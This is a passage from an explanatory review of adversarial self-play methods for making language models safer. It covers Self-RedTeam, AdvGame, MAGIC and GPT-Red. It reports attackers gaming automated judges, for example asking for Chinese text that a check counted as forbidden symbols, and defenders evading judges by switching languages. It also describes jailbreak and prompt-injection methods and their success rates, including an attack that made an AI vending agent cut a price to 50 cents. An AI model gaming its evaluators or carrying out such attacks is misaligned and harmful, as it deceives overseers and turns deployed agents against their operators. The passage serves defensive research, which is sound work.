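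Two further comparisons suggest that the games matter less than the reasoning that accompanies them. Training on the larger model's solutions to ordinary reasoning problems raised the same model's score to 60.8, about as much as the three games did. When Li and colleagues used a wider set of games but kept only the moves, without the written reasoning, the score fell to 28.8, well below where it started. The average did rise with variety, from 59.1 with four families of games to 63.5 with 23.

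Even if the transfer is real, it is not evidence of worst-case robustness. A benchmark score is an average over a fixed set of questions, and nobody chooses those questions to exploit the model's particular mistakes, so a model can gain ten points and still always fail on some input.

The game results in *SPIRAL* don't fill this gap, because they are win rates against other models and earlier copies of the same model. Such figures can be misleading. The model trained only on negotiation won 98.6% of its games of Pig Dice, a simple dice game, against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only 1.1% against the models trained on tic-tac-toe and poker.

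A direct test would be easy to run because Kuhn poker has only 12 situations that players can tell apart. Researchers could sample a model's choices in each one many times, before and after training, and calculate its exploitability almost exactly. Even a large improvement would show only that the model had become harder to beat at Kuhn poker. Its new reasoning skills might make it harder to fool elsewhere, but Panfilov and colleagues' results suggest that those skills would be just as useful to an attacking model.

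## Language models trained as attacker and defender

Developers often teach a chatbot to refuse harmful requests by training it on a fixed collection of them. People who want harmful answers reword their requests until one works, and developers add the new wording to the collection. Several research groups have tried to speed up this cycle by turning it into a game. One language model, the attacker, writes requests meant to draw out harmful answers. Another, the defender, answers them, and a third, the judge, scores the exchange. The attacker and defender both train on these scores, so the defender keeps facing new attacks.

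In Go, the rules determine who has won. Here the payoff function is itself a trained model, which makes mistakes.

### Self-RedTeam and its theorem

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. Each round starts from a plain request, either harmful or harmless. The model rewrites the request as the attacker, then answers the new version as the defender. A judge model, WildGuard, then classifies whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.

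The defender gains points for a harmless answer and loses them for a harmful one. It also gains points for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and loses them for doing the opposite. The attacker's score is the negative of this total, so it can also gain points by getting the defender to refuse a harmless request. Without harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything. Two smaller rewards, which are not zero-sum, encourage both roles to follow a set format and the attacker to preserve the original request's intent.

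The theorem concerns a simpler game, in which a harmful answer scores −1 and a safe one scores between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every prompt safely:

1. Suppose some prompt draws a harmful answer at equilibrium. The attacker could send it every time, so the attacker's equilibrium strategy must also hold the defender to −1.
2. A defender that refused everything would score at least 0 against the same attacker.
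3. The defender would therefore gain by switching, so the original pair of strategies was not an equilibrium.

This is the minimax guarantee applied to conversation. A defender can guarantee a payoff of 0 by refusing every request, so a defender with zero exploitability must also guarantee at least 0.

### What the theorem assumes

Liu and colleagues state that the theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training will reach one. It has several other conditions:

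- The defender always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, point out that the guarantee then covers only the average score. Suppose a prompt draws an excellent answer 60% of the time and a harmful one 40% of the time, for an average of 0.2. If the attacker can hold the defender to 0 with other prompts, it has no reason to send this one, and the equilibrium survives. Wen and colleagues therefore require the defender to give its best answer even to prompts that the attacker never sends. This rules out harmful answers, but they can only approximate such an equilibrium in training.
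- A refusal never scores below 0. In the training game, refusing a harmless request costs points, so this depends on how the designers weight the rewards. Liu and colleagues also describe a version of the theorem that forbids the defender to refuse harmless requests. The proof then needs a defender that refuses only harmful ones, and such a defender must be able to tell them apart.
- The attacker can send any prompt that the deployed model will meet. A game with one prompt and one answer leaves out long conversations and documents that the model reads while using tools.
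- Each player can change strategy alone. When one network plays both roles, an update to the attacker also changes the defender.
- The judge is right. "Safe" in the theorem means safe according to the judge.

The last condition matters most because more training can't correct the judge's errors. If the judge classifies some kind of harmful answer as safe, the defender can still give such answers at equilibrium. The attacker gets no reward for eliciting them, so neither player has an incentive to expose the error. The defender may even learn to prefer behaviour that the payoff function wrongly rewards, like the car that drives round the stop line.

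Training stopped well short of the equilibrium in the theorem. The defender came to give harmless answers to its own attacker almost every time, but other attacks still worked. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 86% of the requests in WildJailbreak, a fixed set of disguised requests, before training and to 49% afterwards. An attack that spreads its request over several turns of conversation succeeded 88% of the time before training and 80% afterwards.

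Self-play still did better than training on fixed attacks. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained through self-play gave harmful answers to 37% of WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 51% for a version trained on fixed attacks. Both versions also trained on ordinary conversations to stay helpful. Without that training, the self-play model's harmful-answer rate fell to 27%, but its win rate on a test of general helpfulness dropped from 37% to 21%.

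### AdvGame: separate models and different goals

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue against both the zero-sum payoff and the shared network. In a zero-sum game, the attacker wins whenever the defender answers badly, so it can succeed by making the defender produce gibberish, which teaches the defender little about harmful requests. Sharing a network trains the same parameters toward opposing goals, and a model that can write attacks may be unsafe as a defender. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), however, keeps one model in both roles so that training doesn't depend on a fixed outside attacker.

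Their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models at the same time:

1. The attacker writes two versions of a harmful or harmless request, and a judge rejects any version that changes its meaning.
2. The defender writes two answers to each remaining version.
3. The judge picks the better answer. For a harmless request, this is the more helpful one. For a harmful request, it is the one that better steers the user towards safe, related information.
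4. The judge compares the attacker's two versions by the answers they drew. It favours the version that got more help with a harmful request, or more evasion of a harmless one.
5. Both models learn to make the preferred texts more likely, with a penalty for moving away from their starting points.

The attacker therefore tries to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other, and gains nothing from gibberish.

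Without a zero-sum payoff, the minimax theorem no longer applies, but this may matter less than it seems because the defender sees the prompt before it answers. If the wording reveals whether the request is harmful, the best answer doesn't depend on what the attacker wanted. The attacker's payoff then matters mainly because it determines which prompts the defender practises on. Paulus and colleagues show that an idealised version of their game has a unique equilibrium, which balances the judge's preferences against the penalty for change. At that equilibrium, the defender may still answer some prompts unsafely.

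Training had little effect on the Qwen model's general abilities. Its score on a broad knowledge test stayed at 71.8%. Its score on one test of open-ended answers rose from 55.5 to 61.3, and its score on another fell from 29.9 to 27.6. It answered 94% of harmless requests that looked harmful, down from 100%.

A Llama model's rate of answering the same set of harmless requests fell further, from 99% to 70%, although its rate on a second set rose from 84% to 88%. When Paulus and colleagues trained the Llama model with Self-RedTeam's code, it answered 73% of the first set, while Liu and colleagues report 94% for their own version. Differences in training or judging can evidently change the measured drop a great deal.

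### Tests with adapted attacks

Paulus and colleagues used two kinds of test to compare the original Qwen model with versions trained by Self-RedTeam and AdvGame. In the first, either an attack method searched for prompts that worked on the model being tested, or a trained attacker made ten attempts at each goal. In the second, every model received the same stored prompts. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model produced a harmful answer.

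| Test | Original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted: PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 |
| Adapted: TAP | 48.8 | 40.3 | 10.0 |
| Adapted: GCG | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 |
| AdvGame's attacker, ten attempts | 55.6 | 40.9 | 11.3 |
| Fixed: HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 |
| Fixed: WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 |
| Fixed: DAN | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 |
| Fixed: WildGuardTest | 38.6 | 22.0 | 1.2 |

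The first four rows can be related to exploitability by scoring a harmful answer −1 and any other answer 0. The defender can guarantee 0 by refusing everything, so the value of the game is 0. Each success rate then estimates exploitability in a game where the harmful goal comes from the test set and the attacker chooses the wording. Apart from sampling and judging errors, the rate is a lower bound on that exploitability. In the theorem's game the attacker also chooses the goal, so exploitability is 1 if even one prompt always draws a harmful answer. All three models may well be that exploitable, and the percentages mainly show how many goals are open to attack.

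An attacker can also try more than one method. Paulus and colleagues report each of the four methods separately, so the combined success rate against the AdvGame model could be anywhere from 25% to 54% of the goals. It would be 25% if the strongest method succeeded on every goal that the others did, and 54% if no two methods succeeded on the same goal.

AdvGame was much harder than Self-RedTeam to attack with three of the methods, but not with GCG, which produces unreadable text. Paulus and colleagues deliberately trained only against readable attacks, and suggest that a separate filter can catch unreadable ones. GCG also needs access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for a closed model.

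The comparison's most important omission is an exploiter trained from scratch against the finished AdvGame defender. AdvGame's attacker had trained alongside that defender, which had learned to resist it. In Go, KataGo usually beat the exploiters it had trained against but then lost to new ones. The comparison also left out multi-turn attacks and human testers.

Wen and colleagues tried some of the missing attacks on the Self-RedTeam version of the same Qwen model. One automated method succeeded on 67% of goals, compared with 41% for Paulus and colleagues' strongest attack. A multi-turn attack succeeded on 90% of goals, compared with 95% against the original model. Those multi-turn figures count a goal as achieved if any of ten strategies works, but the share of individual attempts that worked also barely changed, from 50.7% to 50.4%. Against a model trained with MAGIC, Wen and colleagues'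 own method, the automated attack succeeded on 55% of goals and the multi-turn attack on 85%. They did not test AdvGame, so these results don't show how it would do.

Fixed prompts can make a defended model look safer than it is. On HarmBench, the AdvGame model gave harmful answers to 4.7% of fixed attacks, but to between 7% and 25% of adapted ones. Fixed prompts aren't always easier to resist. The Llama model trained with AdvGame gave harmful answers to 42% of the DAN prompts, while the strongest adapted attack succeeded 24% of the time. The two tests use different requests, but prompts written by people can evidently include attacks that an automated search misses.

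Comparing results across papers is less reliable than comparing results within one paper. Three research groups tested the same unmodified Qwen model on HarmBench's stored attacks and, using different judges, measured harmful-answer rates of 28%, 32% and 36%.

### How much the moving opponent contributes

Paulus and colleagues also removed parts of AdvGame one at a time. The figures are again percentages of harmful answers from the Qwen model.

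| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker doesn't learn better attacks | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores each text separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No averaging of recent networks | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

Training the attacker helped, but the form of the judging mattered more. So did generating the training texts with an average of recent networks, which makes learning steadier. Much of AdvGame's lead over Self-RedTeam may therefore come from these choices rather than the type of game. Another version kept the separate models and goals but used a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm with numerical scores. It gave harmful answers to 22% of the WildJailbreak prompts, about halfway between Self-RedTeam and full AdvGame.

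By contrast, Wen and colleagues found that training against an attacker that kept learning made the defender more useful but slightly less safe on WildJailbreak. This defender answered 95% of harmless requests in a separate test, compared with 81% for one trained against a frozen attacker, but gave harmful answers to 20% of WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 13%. Both studies used fixed prompts for these comparisons, so they may have missed some of the protection that training against a learning attacker gives against attacks adapted to the defender.

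A learning attacker can also become repetitive. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained separate Qwen models as attacker and defender, and the attacker settled on a few ways of framing its requests. Two methods for keeping its word choices varied didn't solve the problem. The resulting defenders did about as well as AdvGame on WildGuardTest, but gave harmful answers to 24 to 26% of the DAN prompts, compared with AdvGame's 10%. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the narrow range of attacks may explain the gap. A larger attacker produced a safer defender, reducing harmful answers on WildJailbreak from 32% to 21%.

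### Judges that were not part of training

If a defender has only learned to score well with the judge used in training, evaluating it with a different judge should reveal this. Paulus and colleagues saw something like this when their judge scored texts separately instead of comparing them in pairs. Scores on their validation data looked better, but independent tests showed that the model gave more harmful answers.

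Liu and colleagues replaced WildGuard with another judge during training, and the resulting Qwen model did slightly better on most safety tests. They also used different judges for their adapted attacks and still found an improvement. The gains are therefore unlikely to depend on one judge's quirks. These checks can't rule out errors that all the judges share, which are plausible because developers train judges on similar examples of harm.

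In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model to screen requests to another model. On 1,725 fixed prompts, the guard reduced the rate of harmful answers from 36.0% to 4.6% according to one judge and from 37.1% to 5.3% according to another. Neither judge had supplied the training rewards. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 2.1% to 3.8%.

In some tasks, a computer can check the result without a learned judge. Pahwa and colleagues also trained populations of attackers and defenders on software security. The attacker edits a program to hide a known type of flaw, and the defender reviews the edit. The attacker scores only if the program still works and a test shows that the flaw is real. Judging the edits without running them would have wrongly flagged 18.3% of the edits with no exploitable flaw and missed 4.6% of the edits that had one.

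The trained reviewer was right 87.0% of the time on new edits to the application it had trained on, with flawed and clean edits weighted equally. On four unfamiliar applications in three new programming languages, it scored 64.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. On the same applications, ordinary training on security examples gave 59.3%, and training against a frozen attacker gave 60.8%. The reviewer therefore learned something from the game that carried over, but its advantage over guessing fell from 37.0 percentage points to 14.8.

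Running the code doesn't remove the specification problem either, because each test detects only one type of flaw, and neither player learns anything about types the designers left out. Adding more applications and five types of flaw to training raised the average on unfamiliar applications to 67.6%.

There is little evidence about whether this training carries over to other human languages. Switching languages was an easy way for the defender to evade the judge, so Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it no reward if more than 30% of the letters in its answer to an English request were non-Latin. The rule closes that loophole in training, but it doesn't show whether the defender is safe when users write in other languages.

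### Agents that use tools

In a prompt injection, an outsider puts instructions in a web page, email or file in the hope that an agent reading it will obey them instead of its user. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained a model at OpenAI to carry out such attacks, using about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. In early runs with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of strategies. Training it against many defenders taught it to look for each one's weaknesses.

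OpenAI then used the attacker, GPT-Red, to help train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues excluded the strongest half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks from that training, as well as one dataset from each area and all tasks in which agents write software. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these groups, with a highest rate of 89%. After correcting one grading error, the researchers found that it also resisted every attack in a collection people had written for a public competition.

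GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time when it made new attacks on GPT-5.6 in the competition's scenarios. This is a stronger test than replaying stored prompts, because GPT-Red had repeated access to the model and could revise each attack after seeing the response. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. An attacker trained further against GPT-5.6 might succeed more often, as the retrained exploiters did against KataGo.

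GPT-Red's skills carried over to at least one unfamiliar system, a vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of the system before attacking the real one. It achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

Some attackers in the project also learned to exploit the scoring. In one task, the defender had to avoid emojis and other symbols, and an attacker asked for an answer in Chinese. The automatic check counted the Chinese characters as forbidden symbols, so the attacker won, although the defender had done nothing harmful.
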